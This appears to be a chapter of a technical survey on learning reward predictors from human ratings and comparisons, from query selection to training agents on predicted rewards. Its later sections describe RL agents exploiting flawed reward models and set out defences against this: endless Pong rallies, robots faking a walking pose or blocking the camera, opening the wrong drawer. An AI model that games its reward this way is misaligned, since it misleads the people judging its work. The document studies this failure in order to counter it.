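In *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), a robot learned to grasp a box while a program chose which of its attempts a person should rate. The program summarizes each attempt, or episode, by its outcome, a short list of features chosen by the designer, such as the force on each fingertip. It then fits a Gaussian process to the rated outcomes. This statistical model predicts the rating of a new outcome and gives the prediction's standard deviation, which is small near rated outcomes and large far from them.

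The formulas are short when there is only one rated outcome. If the person gave it the rating R, the model's prediction for a new outcome is

predicted rating = kR / (1 + β)

variance = 1 − k² / (1 + β) + β

Here k is the similarity of the two outcomes, which falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart, and β is the variance of the person's rating errors. With more ratings, the calculation also uses the similarities among the rated outcomes.

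An acquisition function ranks outcomes by how useful a rating would be. Daniel and colleagues tried three standard ones, and a fourth method that switches between them:

- Probability of improvement is the chance that an outcome is better than the best one so far.
- Expected improvement also takes into account how much better it might be.
- The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted rating.

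Suppose the only rated outcome has a rating of 1 and β is 0.1. The table compares a similar outcome (k = 0.88) with a very different one (k = 0.14), using a multiple of 2 for the upper confidence bound.

| New outcome | Predicted rating | Standard deviation | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.80 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.16 | 2.06 |
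| Different | 0.13 | 1.04 | 20% | 0.12 | 2.21 |

The first two functions rank the similar outcome higher, but the upper confidence bound ranks the different one higher because that outcome's rating is more uncertain.

The robot cannot produce a specific outcome on request, so the program chooses among those the robot has already produced. It requests a rating for the top-ranked outcome only if the standard deviation is more than λ times the typical rating error, √β. In the example, this ratio is 2.0 for the similar outcome and 3.3 for the different one, so with λ = 3 only the different one would qualify. After each rating, the program refits the model and ranks the outcomes again, stopping when the top-ranked outcome fails this test or already has a rating. It then uses the predicted ratings as rewards for all the new episodes and updates the policy.

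Each reward covers a whole episode, so the method does not make the reward dense. The method works with policy search, which adjusts a fairly short list of movement parameters after each batch of episodes and needs only one reward per episode.

In a simulated reaching task with a scripted scorer, the acquisition functions led to similar final performance, but the upper confidence bound used far more ratings than the others. Probability of improvement used the fewest and had the lowest final performance. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance. When Daniel and colleagues tried to predict the rating directly from the robot's 100 movement parameters instead of from outcome features, they had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

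#### Ratings that would change the policy

A rating can improve the reward predictor without improving the policy, for instance if it is for a type of grasp the robot no longer tries. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) therefore proposes expected policy divergence, which estimates how much a rating would change the next policy.

The program first works out the next policy, π̃, from the current predictor. For each candidate outcome, it then imagines a rating one standard deviation above the prediction, refits the predictor and works out the next policy again, π\*. It does the same for a rating one standard deviation below. The value of asking is the average of

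KL(π\* ‖ π̃)

over the two imagined ratings. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. The program asks for the rating if this average is at least κ. For a policy that draws one movement parameter from a normal distribution, κ = 0.02 corresponds to shifting the mean by a fifth of its standard deviation.

In the reaching task, expected policy divergence performed as well as probability of improvement with fewer ratings. It used no more ratings after about 400 episodes, when the policy had settled, whereas probability of improvement continued to use them. In a simulated task where the robot had to swing a pendulum upright, expected policy divergence needed less than half as many ratings as probability of improvement and did slightly better.

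Daniel and colleagues then tested it on a real robot with a one-metre pendulum. The outcome had two features, how far the pendulum stayed from upright and its energy. A designer would have trouble choosing a target energy, but the program could learn a suitable one from the ratings. The robot learned the swing in all three trials, using about eight ratings on average.

#### The grasping experiment

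In the grasping experiment, a five-fingered robot hand had to pick up a 350-gram box without a camera. Each trial had 150 episodes, and an expert rated selected grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. The robot learned a good grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third trial, a thumb joint failed after about 80 episodes. The robot had to find a new grasp, and the program requested more ratings because the new outcomes were unlike earlier ones.

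For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward that aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. With this reward, the robot learned to pick up the box reliably in two trials, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. With the learned reward, the robot did keep the orientation, although that reward used the same force measurements. The person giving the scores could see the orientation, and the model learned which forces went with it.

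This is limited evidence against hand-written rewards in general. The researchers called their own formula naive, and they gave all the ratings on the real robots themselves. More encouragingly, the six ratings from the first trial were enough to teach the robot to grasp a wooden pestle with no new ratings, though the researchers tried this only once.

### Choosing clips for a neural network

A neural network that predicts rewards from joint angles or images does not normally give a standard deviation, so Christiano and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by training three networks on different random samples of the comparisons. For every pair of clips shown to a person, the program drew ten candidate pairs and kept those on which the networks' predictions differed most. If the networks give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, a comparison could show which network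 is right. If all three give 50%, meaning that the clips are about equally good, the pair is less likely to be chosen.

In some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than choosing those on which the networks disagreed most. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as expected policy divergence tries to do. The result cannot be explained by clips that were hard to judge, because a scripted scorer gave the answers. Three networks may be too few to estimate uncertainty well, or the clips on which they disagree may be too unusual to matter for the policy.

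Liu and colleagues, who turn scores into pairs, use a simpler rule. Their program predicts the return of each new episode, groups the episodes into k clusters by predicted return, and asks a person to score the episode nearest the centre of each cluster. Suppose seven out of ten episodes have predicted returns near 2, two have returns near 20 and one has a return of 50. A random choice of three has a 29% chance of including only episodes with returns near 2, but clustering with k = 3 would select one from each group. Two episodes with very different gaits but the same predicted return would fall into the same cluster, even if a person would score them differently.

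With this method, about 300 human scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press a button. Liu and colleagues did not compare clustering with choosing episodes at random, so we don't know how much clustering helped.

R4, the ranking method of Kharyal and colleagues, selects some episodes with high predicted returns and others with lower ones from the 50 most recent. It then shows the person either a random segment or the one with the highest predicted return. The person therefore gives feedback on both ordinary behaviour and promising behaviour, including any whose return the predictor has overestimated.

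#### When to ask

All three groups asked for more feedback early in training. Liu and colleagues requested scores for 5 out of every 10 episodes at first, and for 10 out of every 100 once the agent reached about a quarter of the maximum return. Christiano and colleagues made the rate of questions inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, which gives as many questions between one and two million steps as between two and four million.

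Early feedback keeps the agent from practising for long on a nearly random reward, but some questions must come later because the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. In the Atari game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to very long rallies.

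Kharyal and colleagues tested how much their choices of clips and timing helped. In two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without either. Using just one maintained performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. The methods they compared with R4 did worse on the same schedule, so the schedule is not better in general.

#### Scores from a selected sample

When a program chooses informative episodes for people to score, the scores don't represent the policy's overall performance. Suppose 90 of the latest 100 episodes are good walks that deserve an 8, and ten are falls that deserve a 2. The true average is 7.4, but if the program selects one walk and one fall, the average score is 5. A program that selects the most promising episodes would make the policy look better than it is.

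The scores can still help train the predictor, which needs examples of falls to learn how behaviour relates to scores. But their plain average does not measure the policy's quality. Measuring that requires scores for some randomly chosen episodes.

### Provisional labels for unscored episodes

A program can give an unscored episode a provisional label and correct the label later. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* for a simulated robot arm with four tasks, such as stacking a toy banana. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded episodes. They had about 8,000 episodes for each task and could use half of them to train the reward predictor. The correct reward was 1 on steps where the task was solved and 0 on all others.

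The experiments tested two kinds of labels, both produced by a script. Episode-level labels marked 181 to 371 episodes per task as successful without showing when the success occurred. Step-level labels gave the correct reward for every step, but only in 16 to 47 successful episodes. All other episodes were unlabelled, including some successes.

The simplest way to use episode-level labels is to label every step of a marked episode 1 and every step of an unmarked episode 0. Many of these labels are wrong, but they can still be informative. Suppose the task is solved on 10% of the steps in marked episodes and on 3% of the steps in unmarked ones. If both groups have equal weight in the loss, the best prediction for a solved step is

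0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03) = 0.77

and for an unsolved step it is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.97) = 0.48. The agent would therefore still get more reward for solving the task. If unmarked episodes were just as successful as marked ones, both predictions would be 0.5 and the labels would be useless. Provisional zeros therefore work best when success is rare among the unlabelled episodes.

Konyushkova and colleagues improved on this with time-guided labels, which are 1 only after a fixed step t₀ in a marked episode. Their recordings ended 20 steps after a success, so an episode that ends at step 200 was solved at about step 180. If t₀ is 150, about 30 unsolved steps are wrongly labeled 1, compared with about 180 under the simple rule. But all marked episodes share the same t₀, so one that ends at step 120 would get no positive labels.

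To correct such errors, the program splits the episodes in half and trains a predictor on each half. Each predictor then relabels the half it has not seen, so an unmarked success can get a high reward if it looks like the marked successes in the other half. The program then trains new predictors on the new labels. Without the split, a predictor could memorize the wrong labels it was trained on and repeat them.

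#### Results with imperfect predictors

Agents that imitated the marked episodes scored between a third and two thirds as high as agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the refined time-guided reward were among the best in all four tasks and in several cases came close to those trained on the true reward.

With step-level labels alone, the results were sometimes no better than imitation. Adding provisional zeros for the unlabelled episodes brought the results close to those with the true reward, and using eight times as many step-level labels then made little difference. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that step-level labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 marked successes but help when there are only 20 to 50.

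More accurate reward predictors tended to produce better policies, but some inaccurate ones also produced good policies. This tolerance for errors depended on the learning algorithm. Konyushkova and colleagues used critic-regularized regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. Errors in the reward therefore affect which recorded actions the agent copies, but the policy stays fairly close to the recordings. Another algorithm, D4PG, failed to learn a useful policy in any task with a learned reward, although it reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward. Imperfect predictors can therefore be good enough for cautious offline training, but may not be for an agent that freely searches for high predicted reward.

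### Pretraining on poor behaviour

Provisional zeros are more accurate when the designer knows the unlabelled behaviour is poor. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded 50,000 steps of a robot acting at random and labelled each one with the lowest possible reward. They trained the predictor on these labels before asking for any feedback. The agent then practised briefly so the first clips a person judged would show something other than random behaviour.

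They added this pretraining to four methods that learn from comparisons and tested each on nine simulated tasks with a scripted scorer. It significantly improved learning speed or the final result in 23 of the 36 cases and never made either significantly worse. The original methods also received the random recordings, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

The effect was especially large when the feedback consisted of numerical scores for segments.

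| Task | Final return without pretraining | Final return with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking robot | 363 | 931 |
| Cheetah-like running robot | 522 | 863 |
| Four-legged walking robot | 544 | 777 |

Sixteen people also compared clips of two pendulum tasks, with 40 or 48 comparisons per training run. Pretraining again led to significantly faster learning or better final performance in both tasks. This evidence is useful because few studies include such tests. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, and fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than the researchers.

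The method assumes that the recorded behaviour deserves almost no reward. It failed when Muslimani and Taylor used recordings of a fully trained agent, because the predictor learned to give good behaviour a low reward. Even random behaviour can be a problem under some reward functions. In Walker2D, an untrained robot earns 1 on each step until it falls, so labelling those steps 0 would train the predictor to give no reward for staying upright.

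Later feedback can correct such errors if the program also updates the rewards of the stored steps. Performance fell when Muslimani and Taylor kept the zeros fixed throughout training. It also fell when they pretrained the predictor on random numbers instead of recorded steps, so the predictor has to learn what poor behaviour looks like, not just start with low outputs.

### Confident guesses about unlabelled steps

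A program can also label unscored behaviour with the predictor's guesses. SURF, one of the four methods that Muslimani and Taylor extended, does this for pairs of clips that no person has compared. It adds the predictor's guess to the training data if the predictor is at least 99% confident about which clip a person would prefer.

*Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) applies a similar idea to single steps. The method keeps a list of the non-zero rewards the agent has received. For each step with a reward of zero, a classifier estimates how well each reward on the list would fit. If its confidence in one of them is above a threshold, that value replaces the zero. A threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 worked best in the paper's tests.

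They also train the classifier to give consistent answers for a slightly altered and a strongly altered copy of the same state. The loss increases if the two predictions differ. This lets the classifier learn from steps whose correct label is unknown.

The method assumes that similar steps deserve similar rewards and that steps with different rewards form separate groups. These assumptions can be false near the moment of success. A robot hand that touches a cup and one that stops a millimetre short are in almost the same state, but only the first has completed the task. If the classifier rewards both, the agent may learn to stop just short. The program may also train on its own confident but wrong labels, which can reinforce the mistakes.

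In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, Li and colleagues' method reached nearly twice the best score of an earlier method that did not learn from zero-reward steps in this way. Its best scores averaged only 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104. This measure records only the highest score up to each point in training, so it favours occasional lucky episodes over reliable play.

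These experiments did not use human scores, and a zero in their data was a real reward rather than a missing score. The same technique could label unscored episodes, but the classifier would first need enough human scores to make its confidence meaningful.

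## Training a policy on predicted rewards

Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train an agent on predicted rewards. Unlike true rewards, predicted rewards change whenever people supply new judgements, and they contain errors that the agent can exploit to raise its return.

### The training loop

The program repeats five steps until the agent performs well enough or the budget runs out:

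1. The agent runs some episodes with its current policy, and the program stores every step.
2. The reward predictor assigns a reward to each step.
3. The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted return.
4. The program selects some of the new episodes or segments, and a person judges them.
5. The program refits the predictor to all the judgements collected so far.

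In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz et al. (2018) used a version of this loop for nine games. Their agent first learned to imitate a human expert's games, and an annotator, usually a script, compared 500 pairs of clips from the agent's early play. The agent then practised for 50 million steps while the annotator made up to 6,300 more comparisons. Each comparison used two clips of 25 steps, so the annotator saw at most 0.7% of the agent's experience.

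Christiano and colleagues ran the acting, judging and refitting at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a contractor's answer. In the Atari games, they also trained the predictor on the first comparisons before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts with an untrained predictor may get stuck in a bad policy.

### Rewards that change during training

Refitting the reward model can change the scale of the rewards without changing their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a more certain preference requires a larger difference in predicted return, so new comparisons that confirm an existing order can increase the scale. The policy update size and entropy bonus chosen for the old scale are then no longer suitable.

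Normalisation removes this problem. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled the predictor's outputs every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose this standard deviation by trial and error and report that training was very sensitive to it.

Averaging the outputs of several predictors, called an ensemble, reduces the effect of any one predictor's errors. Christiano and colleagues normalised each predictor's outputs before averaging them. Suppose two of three predictors rate action A above action B by 1, and the third, whose outputs are four times as large, rates B above A by 4. The plain average is 2/3 higher for B. After rescaling, the third predictor rates B above A by only 1, and the average is 1/3 higher for A, the action that most of the predictors rate higher.

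Old rewards in the agent's stored experience also distort what it learns after the predictor is refit. Suppose the first predictor gives a crouching robot 0.2 per step, and a refit changes this to −0.1. With γ = 0.99, crouching indefinitely is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 under the old reward and −10 under the new one. If half of the stored crouching steps still carry the old reward, the agent learns from an average of 0.05 per step and values crouching at 5, even though the current predictor penalizes it.

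Christiano and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using TRPO and A2C, which learn only from the latest episodes. These algorithms soon discard rewards from an old predictor, but they also discard the experience that came with them. The agent then needs more episodes to learn, and people may have to give more feedback.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) keeps old experience and corrects its rewards. It uses SAC, which learns repeatedly from stored steps. After each refit, the program runs the new predictor on every stored step and overwrites the old reward, which takes no new simulation or human time. This relabelling significantly improved performance in a test with a four-legged walking robot, 1,400 scripted comparisons and ten runs. Ibarz and colleagues also kept rewards up to date, but did so by storing none and computing them each time the algorithm drew a step from memory.

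Relabelling also lets the agent learn from experience it gathered before the first question. For its first 10,000 steps, the PEBBLE agent is rewarded for novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and one of the most similar states it has visited. This gives the person more varied behaviour to compare than random movement would. After the first refit, predicted rewards replace the novelty rewards, and the agent can learn the task from the same steps. Adding this phase further improved the four-legged robot's learning.

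### Replacing the reward or adding to it

The loop described so far replaces the true reward with the predicted one. If an instrument can detect success in every episode, the program can instead add either the predicted reward or γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to this sparse signal, where the potential Φ is the predictor.

The table shows how much the choice matters by comparing the undiscounted returns of three policies for a robot arm that has 100 steps to put a cup on a shelf. The arm earns a reward of 1 for success, which ends the episode, and the predictor estimates its progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The first policy makes steady progress and finishes at step 50. The second reaches a progress of 0.9 at step 45 and hovers there until time runs out. The third hovers in the same place but finishes at step 100.

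| Reward | Finishes at step 50 | Hovers, never finishes | Hovers, finishes at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted progress alone | 25.5 | 70.2 | 70.5 |
| Success + 0.1 × progress | 3.55 | 7.02 | 8.05 |
| Success + 0.01 × progress | 1.255 | 0.702 | 1.705 |
| Success + progress as a potential | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Replacing the true reward with a predicted one preserves the best policy only if that policy also has the highest predicted return. If the reward at each step is an estimate of progress, an agent can earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task. This happens even when every estimate is accurate, because an agent that stays where the estimate is 0.9 collects that reward again at each step. A predictor fitted to human evaluations of whole episodes would probably score hovering correctly once a person had judged some examples of it.

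Adding predicted rewards can change the optimal policy. In this example, giving them a small enough weight makes success worth more than failure, but the agent still gets more reward by delaying than by finishing promptly. Discounting would reduce the incentive to delay and might remove it.

By the theorem of Ng and colleagues, shaping with a potential does not change which policies are optimal for the success signal, however inaccurate the predictor, provided the potential is zero at the end of every episode. This guarantee still holds after the predictor is refitted if the program relabels all stored steps with the new potential, because the shaping terms then cancel as before. An inaccurate predictor can still slow learning. A good potential estimates the return still to come, so a predictor of single-step rewards is the wrong kind of model for this purpose.

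Both reward addition and potential-based shaping require a success signal in every episode. If human scores for 50 of 10,000 episodes are the only evidence of success, the agent has to train on predicted rewards alone in the other 9,950.

### FRESH and DenseReward

Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, added human feedback to the score of two Atari games that standard algorithms play badly. In Bowling, the points for knocking down all the pins arrive only after the next turn, and in Skiing the agent learns how many gates it missed only at the end. A person watched recorded play and marked single actions and states as good or bad. From these marks, a network with ten separate outputs for actions and ten for states learned to predict the feedback. The agent's reward became

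game reward + 0.2 × (1 if the action matches the predicted best action) + 0.1 × (1 if the next state is predicted to be good)

The program paid each bonus only if the ten outputs agreed closely enough.

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling over five runs, 21% more than a human expert, while a standard algorithm without feedback reached 70.5. In Skiing it scored −4,400, equal to the expert. The Bowling result is weak evidence that combining the two rewards helps, because Deep TAMER, which learns from human feedback alone, had already reached about 180. The Skiing result is stronger evidence, because FRESH outscored an agent that simply took the action the feedback network rated best.

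The added reward also created the kind of loop that hand-written shaping produces. Early in training, the agent could get stuck in one place and keep collecting bonuses. A game of Bowling has at most 20 rolls. If each roll brings one game reward of at most 1, the game rewards total at most 20, which an agent can match with 67 steps of full bonuses. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for steps on which the screen barely changed, and this worked in both games. They note that a potential-based version would remove the loop without the penalty, but they left it for future work.

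In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor for robot arms without any human scores of the agent's episodes. Their program deliberately causes failures in a simulator by switching off collision avoidance so that the arm hits something, shifting the grasp so that the hand closes on air, or twisting the arm until the object falls. Each step gets an automatic label between 0 and 1 that rises with progress and falls after a mistake. Fang and colleagues combined these recordings with episodes from other collections, about 27,000 in all, and trained a vision-language model to estimate progress from the instruction, the current camera image and two earlier images. Leaving out the failures raised the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131.

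In simulation, the agent's reward was the success signal plus a small multiple of the estimated progress. The model rated progress once every five steps, and each rating was weighted by 5/T, where T is the maximum length of an episode, so the progress terms could not add up to more than 1. Without discounting, a failed episode therefore cannot earn more than a successful one, though a slow success may still earn more than a quick one. Fang and colleagues describe the resulting success rates as competitive with or better than those from the success signal alone.

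On a real robot, they used a different combination:

reward = −1 + estimated progress

Every step's reward includes a −1, except the last step if the robot completes the task. The reward is at most 0 until then, so the robot never gains reward by waiting. With the progress term, the robot stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials and put a ball in a basket in 7 of 10, compared with 6 and 4 after the same training without the term. With so few trials, these differences could easily be due to chance.

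### How selection favours errors

Training selects for behaviour with a high predicted return. A prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the reward model greatly overestimates it, and training makes both kinds of behaviour more frequent.

Suppose 100 candidate policies have true qualities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor adds an independent error that also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected prediction for the winner is

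2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the predictions, and therefore to the winner's lead. The winner's expected true quality is only about 1.8, compared with 2.5 when choosing with a perfect predictor.

Stronger selection widens the gap between predicted and true quality, but in this example true quality still rises. It can fall if the predictions for a few candidates are very wrong. For instance, one candidate in 1,000 might be a behaviour unlike any that people have judged, with a true quality of −3 and a predicted quality of 7.

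| Candidates | Prediction for the winner | True quality | True quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

The second and third columns leave out the rare candidates. The last column includes them and shows over-optimisation. A sample of 100 has a 10% chance of containing a rare candidate, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains one, which is then selected. Measuring accuracy on typical behaviour does not reveal the problem, because 999 candidates in 1,000 have only ordinary errors.

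### Cases of exploited predictors

Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent using only comparisons from early in training, and it played endless rallies without scoring. A script made the comparisons, so human error did not cause this. A beginner at Pong loses far more points than it wins, which may be why the reward predictor learned about losing points but not about winning them.

Ibarz and colleagues found that even a reward predictor trained on labels from a whole training run can fail when it is used to train a new agent. They took the predictor from the most successful run in each of nine games, froze it and trained another agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose predictor was updated as they trained, although a finished predictor should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private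 Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The labels had covered the first agent's behaviour, but the new agent could find gaps in them that the first had never reached.

Some bad incentives come from the human judgements themselves, so a predictor that fits those judgements perfectly will still mislead the agent. Ibarz and colleagues found that annotators often preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference produced "reward pits", where the agent repeated a fruitless movement because the predictor rewarded it.

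In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2021) describe similar failures in simulated robots and call them reward delusions. They fitted predictors to the benchmark rewards of recorded episodes, using 50 episodes each for walking and lifting a toy banana, and 200 for stacking blocks. The recordings ranged from random movement to expert behaviour. The walking robot learned to stay still in a pose that looked like walking. In the lifting task, the arm dropped the banana but still received a high predicted reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In the stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the blocks.

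### Measurements from 2026

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures how true return changes as a robot searches harder for predicted reward. The robot starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour and uses the predictor to choose between plans, not to train the policy. At every step, it considers 256 random variations of the policy's next 20 actions and executes the first action of a weighted average of these plans. The plans have similar weights under gentle search, but as the search gets harder, nearly all the weight shifts to the plan with the highest predicted return. The robot simulates each plan with the exact simulator, so the predictor is the only learned part of the search.

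| Task and comparisons | Imitation policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-like robot, 2,000 from crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 from crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 scripted | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 scripted | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

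The predictor does not fully explain the hopper result, since hard search also made the robot fall over with the true reward. In the other four rows, hard search did well with the true reward and badly with the learned one. On another task, opening a window, hard search with a learned reward did better than no search. Each figure is an average of 10 or 20 runs.

The drawer predictor trained on human comparisons failed in all 20 runs under hard search, although it agreed with 97% of the human choices that Bakshi and Bose held out for testing. Further tests suggested that it failed because the person had been unable to tell the clips apart in 55 of the 300 pairs. When a script ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the drawer opened in six of ten runs, but it never opened when the script ordered only the other 245. The robot's candidate plans are usually close variations of one another, so it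 needs a predictor that can rank plans that differ only slightly.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores a video of the robot against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle one of several drawers. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot, the policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials after Robometer training, compared with 8% before it and 10% after training on the success signal.

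Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common after training, so this is not over-optimisation in the strict sense. Most failures achieve little and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores almost as high as success. If training maximises predicted reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, the optimal policy multiplies the frequency of each episode by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Before training, 17% of episodes were successes, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% were wrong-drawer failures, with an average of 0.61. The average over all episodes was 0.32, so the rest averaged about 0.18. With β = 0.5, and each type of episode at its average score, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

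A person can use the same reasoning as a check before training. They label one batch of the initial policy's episodes and compare the average predicted reward of each type of failure with that of the episodes it could replace. If a failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would stack the wrong block more often, and this failure rose from 20% to 69% of episodes. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled episodes, which is far fewer than the 5,040 episodes in one training run but may be too many when people can score only 50.

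### Fresh scores

The most direct defence against the agent exploiting the predictor is to keep asking people to rate its latest behaviour. Once an exploit becomes common, it appears in the clips people see, and their low ratings correct the predictor. Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the predictor was frozen. With continuing feedback, the game score still sometimes fell temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

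Bakshi and Bose compared two ways of using 500 scripted comparisons on the drawer task. Hard search reached a return of 504 when all the comparisons were of recordings made in advance, and 834 when half were of episodes from the planner itself. At the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured for non-experts, the 250 comparisons of planner episodes would take a person about half an hour.

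Similarly, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations with language models that over-optimisation decreased over successive rounds of feedback and refitting, as the reward models came closer to the true reward.

### Pessimism under disagreement

New human scores correct an exploit only after the agent has found it. Training can also lower the predicted reward where an ensemble of reward models disagrees, for instance by subtracting the standard deviation of the predictions from their mean. For example, three models might predict rewards of 5, 5 and 5 for one behaviour and 9, 6 and 3 for another. The second behaviour has the higher mean, 6, but its standard deviation is 3, so its adjusted reward is 3. The first behaviour's reward stays at 5, so training favours the first.

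In the drawer task with 500 scripted comparisons, this cautious ensemble raised the return under hard search from 504 to 801. Adding comparisons of the planner's own episodes raised it to 975, above the imitation policy's 898. The ensemble helped little or not at all in the other tasks. Predictors trained on the same comparisons share many of their mistakes, and Bakshi and Bose found that the disagreement between predictors understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

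Xu and Denil tried an even more cautious rule, taking the lowest prediction in the ensemble. This helped at first in the walking task, but performance then fell because no predictor was reliable in the states the agent had reached. They had more success with a second network that estimates whether a state resembles the labelled ones and sets the reward to zero if it does not.

If this second network is trained to treat every state the agent visits as unfamiliar, it eventually rejects good behaviour as well. Xu and Denil instead treated the agent's states as an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, with an assumed share of each. With this method, agents did about as well in the lifting task as those trained on the true reward, and they also learned to stack blocks. The assumed share had to suit the task, and Xu and Denil found it by trial. The method also requires rewards that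 are never negative. If the rewards are normalised to a mean of zero, a reward of zero is average and does not discourage the agent.

### Limits on policy change

A program can also limit how far the agent moves from behaviour that people have judged. Bakshi and Bose proved a bound for their planner:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σs

The gains are relative to weighting all plans equally. Here σ is the standard deviation of the predictor's errors across the plans, and s measures how unequal the weights are. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1).

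Suppose the predicted returns of 256 plans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. Choosing the single best plan gives an expected predicted gain of about 2.8, but s is 16, so the guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. Dividing the weight equally among the best 64 plans lowers the predicted gain to 1.27 and s to 1.73, so the guaranteed gain is 0.40. These guarantees are worst cases, and the single best plan will usually do much better than its guarantee.

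The rule requires an estimate of σ. Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own plans and counting how often the predictor gave the same ranking. If the predictor matches their rankings no more often than chance, the planner does not search. The table compares this calibrated limit with the cautious ensemble.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, scripted | Drawer, human | Plate |
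|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, no defence | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated limit | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |

The calibrated limit prevented the worst losses, but in every task except the hopper the robot would have done better by following the imitation policy without search. The rankings in the table came from the true reward, which a real robot would not have. When a person ranked the 100 pairs instead, the drawer opened in all ten runs if that person had not labelled the training clips, but in only five of ten if they had, because the predictor had learned their biases.

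Limiting policy change does not help if the exploited behaviour is already common. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the initial policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed the increase. They reduced the problem by changing the reward. After each episode, their program returned any objects not mentioned in the instruction to their original places in the simulator, re-rendered the images and scored those. Wrong-drawer failures then scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

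### Early stopping

If true quality first rises and then falls, training should stop near the peak. Bakshi and Bose found that the change in true return roughly followed a curve

ad − bd²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. If a and b are positive, the peak is at d = a/(2b). For the cheetah-like robot and the hopper it was near 1.2 and 1.0. In the drawer and plate tasks with 500 comparisons, a was negative, so any search at all reduced the return. In the window task the return kept rising, and stopping early would have wasted part of the gain.

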